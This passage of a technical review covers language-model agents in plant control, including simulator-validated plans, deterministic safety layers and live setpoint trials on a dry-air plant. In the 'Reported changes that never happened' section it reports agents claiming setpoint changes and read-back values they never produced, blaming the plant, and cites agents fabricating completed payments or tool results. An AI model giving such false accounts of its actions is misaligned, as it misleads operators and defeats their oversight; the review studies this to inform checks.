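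Braun and colleagues are more sceptical of some claims that physics also helps models generalise, infer causes or be easier to interpret, because they find too little evidence for them. Physics in the model also doesn't protect it from a bad input. If the sensor for the bearing's speed reads 5% high, the model will check for a cracked outer ring at 113 knocks a second instead of 108.

### Failures that nobody listed

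A failure table covers only the faults its writers thought of, and the benchmarks have the same limit. Every question in IBM's set has a right answer among the options, and the espresso machine always has one of nine known faults. An agent that does well on them has learned to pick the best match from a list, so it can misdiagnose a fault that is not on the list.

Suppose a forklift has knocked the imaginary kiln's door slightly ajar. The moisture sensor is fine and the wood is losing 200 kilograms of water an hour, but 20 of them escape through the door and only 180 pass through the vent. The balance shows a gap, as it would for almost any fault of this size, including faults that aren't in the table. An agent that picked the closest row in the table would diagnose a moisture sensor that drifts low, because the reading is on schedule and too little water is leaving through the vent. When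 the reading reached 18%, the agent would estimate the true figure at 22.2% and keep the kiln running for about another nine hours. The wood would end at about 13.3%, slightly worse than with the drifting sensor, and this time the agent's correction would have caused the damage.

A stricter test would have prevented this. A sensor drifting low would make the heating lower than normal, but cold air coming in at the door makes it higher. No row of the table matches all the signs, so the software should report an unknown fault, leave the sensor's calibration alone and ask an operator to weigh a sample. The sample would show that the sensor was accurate, and someone would inspect the kiln. Even the strict test can fail when two faults occur at once. For example, a vent stuck partly shut reduces airflow and a sensor drifting high increases the heating, so together they match no single row or,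 worse, the wrong one.

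## Trying an agent's plan in a simulator before the plant

After diagnosing a fault correctly, an agent must still decide what to do about it. In the imaginary kiln with its door ajar, the agent's correction spoiled the wood, although the command was an ordinary instruction to keep drying. One safeguard is to run each plan in a simulator and pass it to the plant only if the simulated result is acceptable. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) built such a system around small language models and tested it on two simulated plants.

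The first plant copies a laboratory rig in Hamburg that fills three tanks and empties them in turn into a fourth. The agents choose the next step in the sequence and which valves and pumps to switch on. The second plant is a stirred reactor with a cooling jacket that removes the heat its contents give off. Three conventional controllers hold its inlet flow, liquid level and temperature, and the agents can change only the controllers' setpoints.

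### One fault from detection to recovery

One of the reactor's faults is fouling, a deposit on the cooling surface that slows the flow of heat. As the deposit builds up, the temperature controller opens the cooling valve further. Eventually the valve nears its limit and the reactor heats up anyway. Monitoring software, which is not a language model, compares the readings with their ranges in fault-free operation and reports the fault.

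A planning agent then looks up the fault in a knowledge graph, a database of how the plant's parts, functions and limits are connected, and picks a target operating state. A second agent turns this into setpoints. Suppose it proposes a lower reactor temperature. The setpoint is within the permitted range, so a simple limit check would accept it. But the cooling valve can't open any further, and the reactor stays too hot in the simulator, which includes the fouling.

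Fixed rules check the simulated run for violated interlocks and limits, slow recovery, overshoot and valves that move too fast. They reject this plan, and the agent receives a structured report of the checks the plan failed. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, recommends that a report name the limit, the size of the breach and the actuator involved. An agent that reads "Temperature 4 °C too high, cooling valve fully open" can infer that asking for more cooling is pointless.

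On a later attempt, the agent lowers the inlet flow. Less reactant enters, so the reaction gives off less heat and the jacket can remove it. The plan passes, and the reactor runs steadily but makes less product.

If the agent reaches the limit of five new attempts, a fixed fallback policy takes over. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the system, describes a safety system as the last resort, but its published algorithm sends the latest rejected plan to the plant when the attempts run out.

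### How often the agents recovered the plant

Vyas and colleagues ran each fault ten times with each of two OpenAI models, both now dated.

| Plant | Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing rig | Pump failure | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Mixing rig | Weakened pump | 10/10 | 5/10 |
| Mixing rig | Clogged pipe | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Mixing rig | Faulty sensor | 10/10 | 6/10 |
| Mixing rig | Leak | 10/10 | 10/10 |
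| Reactor | Fouling | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| Reactor | Weakened pump | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck nearly shut | 10/10 | 4/10 |

For the mixing rig, this gives 50 successes in 50 runs for GPT-4.1-mini and 41 in 50 for GPT-4o-mini. The paper's own totals are 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, apparently because they include ten fault-free runs per model. A system that fails 5% of the time would still succeed 50 times in a row about 8% of the time, so even a perfect score doesn't rule out a 5% failure rate.

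GPT-4o-mini failed for different reasons. With the weakened pump, the planning agent chose a suitable state, but the second agent also switched on the main pump, which should have stayed off. With the faulty sensor, the planning agent often chose the bypass even though the normal route still worked, and the second agent carried out the wrong plan correctly. With the stuck cooling valve, no run that needed a second attempt succeeded. GPT-4.1-mini typically needed about two corrections for the same fault but always found an acceptable plan, so a failure report helps only if the model can work out what to change.

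In the reactor tests, a run that ended in the fallback policy counted as a failure even if the plant kept running, so the success rate measures how often the language model was useful rather than how often the plant was safe.

A run took 33 to 52 seconds on average, depending on the plant and model. One call to a model took about two to three seconds, and the rest of the time went to looking up information, simulating, checking and repeating steps. Vyas and colleagues consider this fast enough for slow supervisory decisions but not for equipment that needs a response in milliseconds.

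The agents also had an easier task than those at the kiln, because the monitoring software identified the fault for them. Since the plants were simulations too, the results don't show how well the system would work if the simulator differed from the plant.

### Testing changes to a controller

Language models can also propose changes to the controller itself. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this to machines that carry a long sheet of film, called a web, from one roll to another. Too much or too little tension wrinkles or damages the web, and the right motor torques change with the material and the size of the rolls.

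When their model proposes new controller settings, a program tries them in a simulator and applies three tests. The first limits the torque u of every motor i and its rate of change:

u_min ≤ uᵢ(t) ≤ u_max and |duᵢ/dt| ≤ maximum rate

The second requires better control than the present settings give:

‖P_proposed‖ < ‖P_current‖, where P = (tracking error, overshoot, settling time)

Here ‖P‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares. The last test repeats the simulation with physical parameters θ, such as friction and roller radius, shifted by up to ε, and limits the worst deviation of the outputs y from their targets:

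max over ‖Δθ‖ ≤ ε of ‖y(t; θ + Δθ) − y_target(t)‖∞ < δ

The program accepts only settings that pass all three.

The second formula can mislead because it adds quantities in different units. In the paper's simulations, the chosen controller had a tracking error of 0.38 newtons, an overshoot of 16.31% and a settling time of 1.62 seconds. If those numbers go into the formula unscaled, overshoot accounts for almost all of the total. New settings could then triple the tracking error and still count as an improvement if they cut the overshoot to 16.2%. Dividing each quantity by its acceptable value first would prevent this.

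Li and colleagues tested nothing on hardware, although the abstract mentions a laboratory-scale system. Their "real" machine was a second simulation, and they list physical tests as future work. They deliberately made the two simulations differ. The simulator used for checking had a third less friction than the stand-in machine, and its rollers had a 14% larger radius.

These differences were enough to change which type of controller performed better. In the simulator, a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which calculates torques from the current tensions and speeds using fixed gains, had a smaller tension error than model predictive control (0.38 against 0.58 newtons), so the system chose the LQR. On the stand-in machine, the LQR's error was 2.36 newtons, while a model predictive controller's was 1.62.

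The language model then used measurements from the stand-in machine to propose new settings, which had to pass the tests in the inaccurate simulator. After two rounds, the LQR's error fell to 1.04 newtons. In a second scenario, where the web suddenly sped up, three rounds cut the error from 1.67 to 0.29 newtons, compared with 1.01 for model predictive control. The paper does not report retuning the model predictive controller in the same way, so some of this advantage may come from the extra tuning. It also does not report how many proposals the tests rejected. The results are evidence that retuning from measurements can make up for a poor simulator, but not that the tests prevented any harm.

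### Why the final check is ordinary code

Both systems leave the final decision to deterministic code, which always gives the same verdict on the same simulated run. Engineers can read the rule that rejected a plan, test it on old cases and correct it. A language model can give different answers to the same question and may be swayed by a plausible explanation. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues warn that language models may invent component names or ignore an actuator's limits, and a second model can make the same mistakes when it reviews the first one's work.

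In *OperAItor*, the benchmark in which a language-model judge made a small model's results worse, the same underlying model proposed and judged the actions. The judge read a description of the plant but did not simulate anything. Its effect depended on the model. With the three other language models in the study, agents whose actions were validated, whether by the judge or by another method, ended with five to eight plant stops, compared with 18 without an agent. Since a judge does not always do badly, the main argument for code is that engineers can know in advance what it will reject.

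The cheapest checks need no simulator. Code can confirm that a pump exists, that it is available and that the plant's procedures permit the requested step. To catch a plan that is permissible but harmful, it has to predict the consequences. One version of *OperAItor* does this by simulating the next 30 minutes both with the plan and without it. For a variable s with an upper safety limit L, it calculates

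margin = (L − s) ÷ (L − normal value)

The margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. The code rejects a plan if it crosses a limit or makes the smallest margin more than 0.2 lower than it would be without the plan. The simulated distillation column normally runs at 1.0 bar and trips at 1.35 bar. If the pressure would peak at 1.14 bar without the plan, the smallest margin would be 0.6, so the code would reject any plan that takes the pressure above 1.21 bar.

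When no plan can prevent a shutdown, the rule above rejects even a plan that would postpone it, because that plan still crosses a limit. Another version of *OperAItor* ranks the plans and accepts one that delays the shutdown, which gives operators more time. Neither approach helps if the agent has no useful action available. In four scenarios where the condenser lost its cooling, the researchers found no single supervisory action that would have saved the run.

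Code can also enforce a badly chosen limit. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, put a deterministic check between a language model and a simulated distillation column. The check corrected 318 harmful proposals, but 534 of its 590 interventions occurred where the operating target lay exactly on a safety limit, which made even a well-behaved operating point unusable. Moving the target or reviewing the limit would address this conflict, whereas a better language model would not.

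### When the simulator shares the agent's mistake

A simulator provides an independent check only if its errors differ from the agent's. In these systems, the agent often gets its knowledge of the plant from the same digital twin that later tests its plan. If the twin models a fouled heat exchanger as clean, the agent will plan for a clean exchanger and the plan will pass the simulation.

Suppose a reactor gives off 3 kilowatts of heat for every litre a minute of feed. Coolant enters its jacket at 20 °C, a controller holds the reactor at 70 °C, and an interlock trips at 75 °C. With the cooling valve fully open, a clean jacket removes 8 kilowatts for each degree of difference between the reactor and the coolant. A partly open valve removes proportionately less. An agent's plan would raise the feed from 80 to 100 litres a minute, increasing the heat from 240 to 300 kilowatts.

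| Jacket | Heat removed with valve fully open (kW per °C) | Valve opening at 80 l/min | Valve opening at 100 l/min | Temperature at 100 l/min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, as simulated | 8 | 60% | 75% | 70 °C |
| Slightly fouled | 6.5 | 74% | 92% | 70 °C |
| Badly fouled, as in the plant | 5 | 96% | 100% | 80 °C, without the interlock |

A plan can pass in the simulator with a quarter of the valve's range to spare and still trip the interlock in the plant. Stricter validation rules wouldn't catch this, because the simulated run is safe, and neither would a second reviewer who sees only the simulated results. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026), which presents and tests a framework that combines language models with digital twins, warns that several checks can accept the same false evidence if they share a biased simulation. A crude simulator can also mislead the agent before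 the plan is checked, since it may lead a language model to reason about situations that don't exist, as *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (2026) points out.

An engineer can protect against this error by testing the plan across a range of plant conditions, as the robustness test for roll-to-roll machines does. The reactor stays below 75 °C at the higher feed only if the fully open jacket removes at least 300 ÷ 55, or about 5.5, kilowatts per degree. Simulating values from 5 to 8 would therefore reveal the danger, but simulating only 6 to 8 would miss it. Li and colleagues don't say how wide a range they used. Their simulator's friction was 10 units and the stand-in machine's was 15, so a range within 20% of the simulator's value would not have included the true one.

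A wide range also has a drawback. The feed must stay below about 92 litres a minute to be safe with the badly fouled jacket. If the jacket is actually clean, the plant loses 8 litres a minute of the planned feed for no benefit. Engineers can reduce this loss by finding out more about the jacket's present condition.

The simplest check is whether the simulator reproduces the plant as it is now. At 80 litres a minute, the simulated valve is 60% open and the actual valve is 96% open. The reactor temperature doesn't show the difference, because the controller holds it at 70 °C in both cases. Fitting the simulator to the valve position gives the correct heat-transfer figure of 5 kilowatts per degree, and the plan then fails. But the fit depends on having the right coolant temperature. A clean jacket with coolant at 39 °C would need the same valve opening, and the reactor would reach 76 °C at the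 higher feed. The plan should fail whether the jacket is fouled or the coolant is warm, but cleaning the jacket would fix only the fouling.

The agent could also raise the feed in small steps and compare each result with the prediction. At 85 litres a minute, the simulator predicts 70 °C with the valve 64% open, but the plant would reach 71 °C with the valve fully open. Software could stop the increase there, 4 degrees below the limit. Vyas and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring for slow changes in their tutorial. The plant also needs limits on live commands, like those engineers set for agents on a working air-handling plant.

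These methods work only for errors that someone thought to vary or measure. If the simulator has no equation for fouling, varying its settings will not reproduce fouling exactly. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their digital twin can test plans only against faults that engineers have already modelled. In *OperAItor*, the simulator used for checking was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its current state and active faults. The researchers did this to compare validation methods fairly, but the study therefore did not test the effect of simulator error.

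### Can a language model tell when a simulator's error matters?

Every simulator leaves something out, but the omission often doesn't affect the decision. If the agent had wanted to raise the feed only to 82 litres a minute, even the badly fouled jacket would have been adequate. Rejecting every plan because the simulator is imperfect would be as unhelpful as accepting every plan.

Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, tested whether 13 language models could tell when a simulator's recommendation was wrong. Their simulator predicts the performance of computer systems that run language models, so the results may not carry over to plants. They put an error into the simulator and gave each model pairs of problems. In each pair, the flawed simulator recommended the same design for two workloads, but the design was right for only one of them. A model that always trusted the simulator, or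 never trusted it, could solve at most one problem in each pair.

GPT-6 Astra solved both problems in 79 of 87 attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 65. Each of the other 11 models did so in fewer than half of its attempts. In about a quarter of the answers that identified the error, the model still chose the wrong design. When the models were asked to review their answers, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices but changed 10 from right to wrong, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and changed 15 from right to wrong.

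The best models could therefore help engineers look for weak points in a simulator. But they sometimes rejected sound recommendations, even though they could compare the simulator's code with a correct specification. If a reactor is fouled, the specification may describe a clean jacket, just as the simulator does, so evidence of the error has to come from the plant.

### Auditing a trained model one parameter at a time

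A simulator can also test the learned model behind an agent before the agent proposes anything. *Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning* (Wilke, 2026) suggests changing one physical parameter at a time in a simulator, recording how the result changes, and checking whether the trained model's output changes the same way. Because the simulator sets the parameter directly, each run is a do() experiment in causal notation, and operators' habits can't influence the comparison.

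Suppose the imaginary reactor has a clean jacket, a feed of 100 litres a minute and its cooling valve fixed by hand at 75%, which gives a temperature of 70 °C. Suppose also that a model has learned to predict the temperature from records made while the controller was on.

| Single change | Simulator's response | Learned model's response | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed up by 10 l/min | +5 °C | +4 °C | Small error in size |
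| Coolant 5 °C warmer | +5 °C | 0 °C | Coolant temperature hardly varied in the records |
| Cooling valve opened to 90% | −8 °C | +3 °C | The controller opened the valve when the reactor was hot |

An ordinary test on held-out records could miss the last two errors. The audit finds them without disturbing the plant and can cover many more relationships than step tests.

Wilke proposes the audit for science and engineering in general but has not tried it, and the position paper contains no new data or models. The nearest example among the plants discussed so far is the work on commercial cooling systems, where engineers compared each learned model's response to a small setpoint change with their own estimates rather than with a detailed simulator's output.

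Wilke notes that the audit needs to filter out physically impossible changes, such as doubling the flow through a pipe while leaving its pressure drop unchanged. Some parameters, such as fouling, aren't inputs to the learned model. To audit the effect of fouling, an engineer would have to simulate a fouled jacket, feed the resulting sensor readings to the model and compare its predictions with the simulated outcome.

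Wilke also stresses that the audit can be no more accurate than the simulator. Engineers who trust the simulator only roughly can still check whether it and the model agree on the direction and approximate size of each response. If they disagree, either the model or the simulator is wrong, and a small test on the plant can show which. Agreement is weak evidence if the model learned from the same simulator, because it will have copied the simulator's mistakes. A controller trained in simulation, as one was for a gas plant, therefore needs an audit against something else, such as step tests or an independently built simulator.

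## Language-model agents on a working air-handling plant

After an agent's plan passes in a simulator, the agent still has to act on real equipment, and few published studies test that step. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies of language models for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Only four had reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained use. In *Narrow and Deep*, published in October 2026, Joo and Kim let language models change setpoints on a working plant and measured how much a written description of the plant helped the models.

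### The plant and its description

The plant, at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Battery factories make cells in similarly dry air, and conditioning it takes around 43% of the energy used in cell manufacturing, according to *Automated generation of experimentally validated digital twins* (Joo, Han and colleagues, 2026). A rotating wheel filled with a drying agent removes moisture from the air. About two thirds of the dried air passes a cooling coil, heaters and a humidifier on its way to the chamber. The rest is heated to about 130 °C, drives the moisture out of the wheel and leaves as exhaust.

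Operators judge dryness by the dew point, the temperature to which air must cool before its moisture condenses or freezes. Air leaves the wheel with a dew point near −40 °C. Relative humidity is a poor guide in such dry air. At 20 °C, a rise in dew point from −24 to −21 °C raises relative humidity only from about 3 to 4%, and the plant's humidity sensors are unreliable below about 5%. One of the plant's four dew-point sensors, inside the chamber, also reads too high.

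An agent cannot work out facts like these from the tag names. Joo and Kim recorded them in what they call an ontology tower, a network of 162 linked entries about this one plant. It has 42 tags, 34 assumptions, 16 derived quantities and 24 entries for operating lessons, automatic logic and operating limits. The other 46 entries describe equipment and link tags to their addresses in the controller.

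A derived quantity is one that software calculates from measurements. An example is the energy needed to dry the air, which in simplified form is

energy per kilogram of water = heater power ÷ (airflow × water removed per kilogram of air)

An assumption is something the engineers believe but have not measured, such as an atmospheric pressure of 1013 hectopascals or the accuracy of a flow sensor that is due for a recheck. Each assumption has links to the calculations that use it and a status that changes when a measurement confirms the assumption. If the flow sensor read 10% high, the calculated energy would be 9% too low and the plant would look more efficient than it is. Two assumptions about flow sensors affect six derived quantities, and an engineer can follow the links to find which six to recalculate.

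The agents in the main test did not see the derived quantities or their assumptions. They received a text of about 45,000 characters, generated from the plant's descriptive records, that covered each sensor's identity and known faults, how the machines affect one another, their automatic logic, their operating limits and the lessons from the operating journal. None of the tasks required a derived quantity, so the test did not measure whether recording assumptions helps an agent.

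### Nine tasks from the plant's records

Joo and Kim built nine tasks from real records. In five, the agent had to interpret readings from the plant's display, including a humidity tag whose label suggests the wrong location. The other four were incidents to diagnose. Each task had a list of correct findings worth points and a main trap, the misjudgment an agent was most likely to make from the data. In one incident, the unit's automatic control had stopped the drying wheel twice outside its schedule, and the trap was to report this as a fault.

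Joo and Kim tested four open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, gemma-4-31B-it, EXAONE-4.5-33B and GLM-5.2, which has about 750 billion parameters. The models could look up values, trends and past control actions, but only up to the moment of the task. Joo and Kim added information in stages, starting with controller addresses and raw numbers, then tag names and units, then the plant description, then summaries of operating procedures, and finally a tool for searching the journal and other documents. They registered three hypotheses before running 1,304 trials across these stages and some variants.

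A language model, gpt-5.6-sol, scored the answers without being told which model had written them or what information that model had received. As a check, a second model scored 121 of the trials. The two agreed well on whether an agent had avoided the trap, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The second model replaced an earlier one that had had access to the researchers' notes. The human check was much smaller. Joo scored seven trials on which the two judges agreed, and the kappa was 0.696, just short of the registered threshold of 0.7.

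### What the description improved

Agents given only raw numbers avoided the main trap in about 6% of trials. Adding tag names and units raised this to 60.5%, and adding the plant description raised it to 80.2%. The second gain, about 20 percentage points, supports the first hypothesis, that plant knowledge helps agents avoid the trap, but its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3 to 38 points.

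The interval is wide because the gain differed greatly between tasks. In four tasks, every agent that finished already avoided the trap with tag names alone. In two diagnosis tasks whose lessons were missing from the description, the rate changed by +13 and −3 points. Nearly all of the average gain came from the other three tasks, where the description stated the answer and the rate rose by 45 to 70 points. The registered test gave a p-value of less than one in a million, but the p-value rose to 0.025 when Joo and Kim allowed the gain to vary between tasks. The agents clearly used what the description contained, but the test offers little evidence that the description helped them with problems it did not cover.

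The second hypothesis, that larger models gain more, failed. The table shows each model's average score as a share of the available points.

| Model | Tag names only | Description in the prompt | Documents behind a search tool | Description behind query tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| gemma-4-31B-it | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| EXAONE-4.5-33B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
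| GLM-5.2 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

The smallest model with the description outscored the largest model without it. This is useful for plants that keep their data on site and can only run a small model. But the description has to be in the prompt. The search tool gave access to documents with more information, but the agents used it in only 21 of 108 trials. The query tools, which let an agent look up individual entries in the network, worked well for the two models that used them properly. Of the other two, EXAONE called them in only 2 of 27 trials, and Qwen called them often but gave no answer in 13.

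### A normal status flag and an abnormal cycle

One lesson in the description is that the drying unit's status flag can show normal operation while the unit is cycling abnormally. This lesson almost certainly comes from the incident in which the unit oscillated, because that is the only drying-unit incident whose lesson had been added to the description.

Invented readings show how the flag could mislead an agent.

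| Time | Status flag | Heater power (kW) | Dew point after the wheel (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Normal | 5 | −40 |
| 10:10 | Normal | 0 | −31 |
| 10:20 | Normal | 5 | −40 |
| 10:30 | Normal | 0 | −31 |

A flag shows only the condition its programmer chose, such as the absence of an alarm. If no reading here crosses an alarm limit, the flag stays normal. An agent that checks the flag at 10:20, sees a dew point of −40 °C and stops there will report a healthy unit. One that knows the lesson will ask for the trend, notice the heater switching on and off, and recommend switching the unit from automatic to manual, which worked in the real incident.

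Without the lesson in the description, every agent still avoided the task's main trap. But the share of points they earned for the remedy fell from 100% to 41%, so the lesson mainly helped them work out how to fix the problem.

### Lessons left in the journal

Joo and Kim ran 144 trials to compare three ways of giving an agent the lesson from the incident it was diagnosing. The journal still contained the original record of that incident, and the agents could search it, but hardly any did.

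| Incident | Lesson in the plant description | Journal record in the prompt | Record only in the searchable journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drying unit oscillates | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Low airflow sets off a series of stops | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Drying unit repeatedly stops itself | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Setpoints changed from another computer | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

For the first two incidents, agents with only the journal used the search tool in 4 of 24 trials and found the decisive sentence in three, all with GLM-5.2. The third registered hypothesis was that access to an incident's own records would raise the diagnosis score. In the main test, agents scored 0.644 with the records in the searchable documents and 0.645 without them (a bonus item allows scores slightly above 1). This hypothesis therefore also failed, as the records could not help agents that did not read them.

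*Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026), a small study of coding agents, found the same habit. The agent could read four useful notes by calling a memory tool, but it never called the tool in 114 turns. When software inserted the notes into the prompt, agents used them.

Placing the right journal record in the prompt worked at least as well as writing a lesson from it. But Joo and Kim knew which record to use, and an agent facing a new fault would not. The plant's journal and documents already run to about 1.5 million characters, too many to include in every prompt. The description contains all 24 lessons and rules in 45,000 characters, but somebody has to keep adding new ones.

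### The route a command takes

In the live runs, an agent could change the plant only through one piece of software, which Joo and Kim call the safety layer. It applies the same checks in the same order whichever model is running. Suppose an agent is trying to warm the chamber. Forty minutes ago it raised the supply-air temperature setpoint from 17 to 18 °C, and now it requests 19 °C. The limits below are invented for this example, except the permitted range and the cumulative limit, which are real.

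| Check, in order | Limit | This command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tag allowed in this run? | Supply-air temperature setpoint only | Supply-air temperature setpoint | Pass |
| Is the value in the permitted range? | 15–21 °C | 19 °C | Pass |
| Has a person changed anything recently? | Not in the last 30 minutes | Last change was yesterday | Pass |
| Is it within the plant's absolute limits? | 12–24 °C | 19 °C | Pass |
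| Is the step small enough? | 1 °C | 1 °C | Pass |
| How much change in the past hour? | 2 °C | 2 °C, with the earlier step | Pass |
| How much change in total? | 3 °C | 2 °C | Pass |
| Has the agent waited long enough? | 15 minutes | 40 minutes | Pass |

The layer writes 19 °C to the controller, reads the setpoint back to confirm it, and records the command. If the agent requests 20 °C 15 minutes later, the layer rejects the request because the change over the past hour would be 3 °C, and records the rejection.

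The limits on change over time are there because the chamber responds slowly. It takes about three hours to complete 63% of its response to a new setpoint, but the test software prompted the agent every ten minutes. Ten minutes after a change, only about 5% of the effect has appeared, so an agent could wrongly conclude that the change had failed and keep adding more. The check for human activity is there because an operator who has just changed something may know about a fault or an experiment that the agent cannot detect.

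Reading the value back matters because a controller can accept a command and not carry it out. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one malformed command to a machine that deposits thin films got a normal reply, left no trace in the log and had no effect. The sender would have treated a power supply as on when it was off.

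### Fourteen live runs

Joo and Kim gave the agents one of two goals. In eight runs, they had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber into a band from −24 to −21 °C. In six, they had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, with anything from 0.3 to 0.9 °C accepted. The agents could change only one setpoint in each run, and had to discover which one, and its limits, from the layer's refusals. GLM-5.2 attempted both goals, and gpt-5.6-sol attempted the first. Nobody approved individual commands, although CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

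The agents reached the band in 12 of the 14 runs. In all eight dew-point runs, they reached it within 15 to 21 minutes of the first accepted command and stayed there. On one night, an agent raised the humidity setpoint from 5 to 6%, then lowered it to 5.5% when the dew point approached the top of the band.

Four of the six temperature runs succeeded surprisingly fast, 57 to 65 minutes after the first command. Each degree on the supply-air setpoint eventually warms the chamber by 0.15 to 0.2 °C, so a rise of 3 °C, the most the layer allowed, should have warmed it by less than 0.2 °C in 65 minutes. Either the chamber responds faster at first than these figures imply, or it was already warming up. A run with the setpoint unchanged would have shown which, but in all 14 runs an agent was trying to reach the band.

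Both failures began on weekdays, when other researchers' experiments had left the chamber warmer than its equilibrium temperature. The chamber would therefore have been cooling while the agent tried to warm it. In one run, the agent sent no command for three hours. Five refusals in a row ended a run automatically, and the other run ended after 41 minutes, probably because the agent kept asking for more after using up its total allowance.

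The layer received 61 commands and refused 25. Fifteen were for a setpoint that was not open in that run, nine exceeded the limit on total change and one was too large a step. The agents could learn the rules only by breaking them, so the share of commands refused is not a rate of misbehaviour. The other checks refused nothing, so the live runs did not show whether they would work. The check for human activity, for example, had nothing to detect because nobody touched the plant during a run.

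### Reported changes that never happened

In at least four of the 14 runs, an agent reported setpoint changes that it had not made. The worst case appears to be the run in which the agent sent no commands for three hours. During that time, it reported five changes and gave read-back values for four of them. It twice saw that the setpoint had not moved and blamed the plant.

Joo and Kim also had the judges compare each factual claim an agent made with the evidence it had at that point. In GLM-5.2's runs, 24 to 68% of claims had no support. For gpt-5.6-sol, which read the plant's data at every turn, the figure was 4 to 19%. GLM-5.2 seemed to do better when each prompt included current readings and it was asked again after answering without using a tool, though those runs were also shorter.

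Agents invent results in other settings too. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported a completed payment while the browser still showed the payment page, and then added the booking to a calendar. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that, after a tool failed, agents stated a value they did not have or invented a reason for withholding it in 10 to 25% of cases. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a way to report failure cut this rate about tenfold. That remedy would not necessarily have helped here, because the agent had not called a tool, so none had failed.

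Ordinary code can catch this kind of false report by comparing it with the log. *APEXA* (2026), a system for running experiments at a synchrotron (a source of intense X-rays), withholds any result that does not come from an executed tool call. On a plant, an operator can read the safety layer's record instead of the agent's account. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging an AI system's actions under its own identity, so that nobody mistakes them for a person's.

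### What the knowledge did and what the limits did

In the replayed tasks, written knowledge improved the agents' reading of the plant. The live runs could not test whether it also improved their control, because every agent had the description, either in the prompt or through query tools. The safety layer may also have contributed to the successes, since only one setpoint was open and even an agent that tried them all at random would have ended up with the right one.

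Knowledge also led the agents to request changes they were not allowed to make. Eleven of the 15 requests for a closed setpoint were for the chilled-water temperature, and the plant's description includes advice to adjust that temperature together with the supply air. Adjusting them together is sensible engineering, and only the layer prevented it. The layer kept every change small and limited to one setpoint, but it has no model of the plant, so it cannot check whether a change is a good idea.

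Suppose an operator asks an agent to hold the chamber's dew point at −24 °C. The sensor in the outgoing air correctly reads −24 °C, but the faulty sensor in the chamber reads −21 °C. An agent that trusts the chamber sensor concludes that the air is too damp and asks to lower the humidity setpoint from 5% to 4%. The agent is allowed to change this tag, the value is within the actual permitted range of 3 to 7%, nobody has intervened and the step is small. The command therefore passes every check, but it makes the air too dry. The 3% minimum keeps the error small, but preventing it requires knowing that the chamber sensor reads high. Trying the command in a simulator first, as Vyas and colleagues do, would not help if the simulator started from the same false reading.

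The description includes that fault because somebody had already found it. It would not have mentioned a sensor that had only just begun to drift, like the one in RISE's timber kiln. Written knowledge can also be out of date, and then an agent may follow it into an error. This happened to Penkov and colleagues, whose agent wrote recipes for X-ray mirrors made of 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers. Each pair had to be 6.85 nanometres thick, of which 5.38 were carbon. The agent calculated the time for each carbon layer from the laboratory's recorded deposition rate:

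5.38 nm ÷ 0.0403 nm per second ≈ 133 seconds

The recipe passed validation without a warning, and the machine completed every step. But carbon was now depositing at about 0.053 nanometres a second, so the carbon layers were about 7 nanometres thick and each pair of layers was 20% too thick. Another run finished normally with nothing in the holder to coat, which neither the agent nor the safety checks could detect.

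In Joo and Kim's terms, the recorded rate was an assumption. If it had been marked as not recently confirmed, the laboratory would have had a reason to test it before making a mirror. Instead, X-ray measurements of the first two mirrors revealed the error. The agent used them to cut the carbon time to 104 seconds, which reduced the error to 2.3%, and a second correction reduced it to 0.8%. People entered those measurements in the laboratory's notebook, and the agent could not alter them.

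## Learned models in two operating plants

Joo and Kim's agents worked in a research facility for a few hours at a time. Learned models also run in commercial plants, where they affect production and energy use every day. Software agents directly control part of the process at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. At two sites of the German chemical company Evonik, models recommend settings and operators decide whether to use them.

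Fadhili's acid gas removal unit removes carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulfide, which raw natural gas often contains. In a typical unit, the gas rises through a column while a solution of amines, chemicals that bind both gases, runs down. Steam heats the solution in a second column until it releases the gases, and pumps return it to the first. Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese automation company that supplied the agents, trained them by reinforcement learning. In this method, software tries actions, gets a score for the results and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well.

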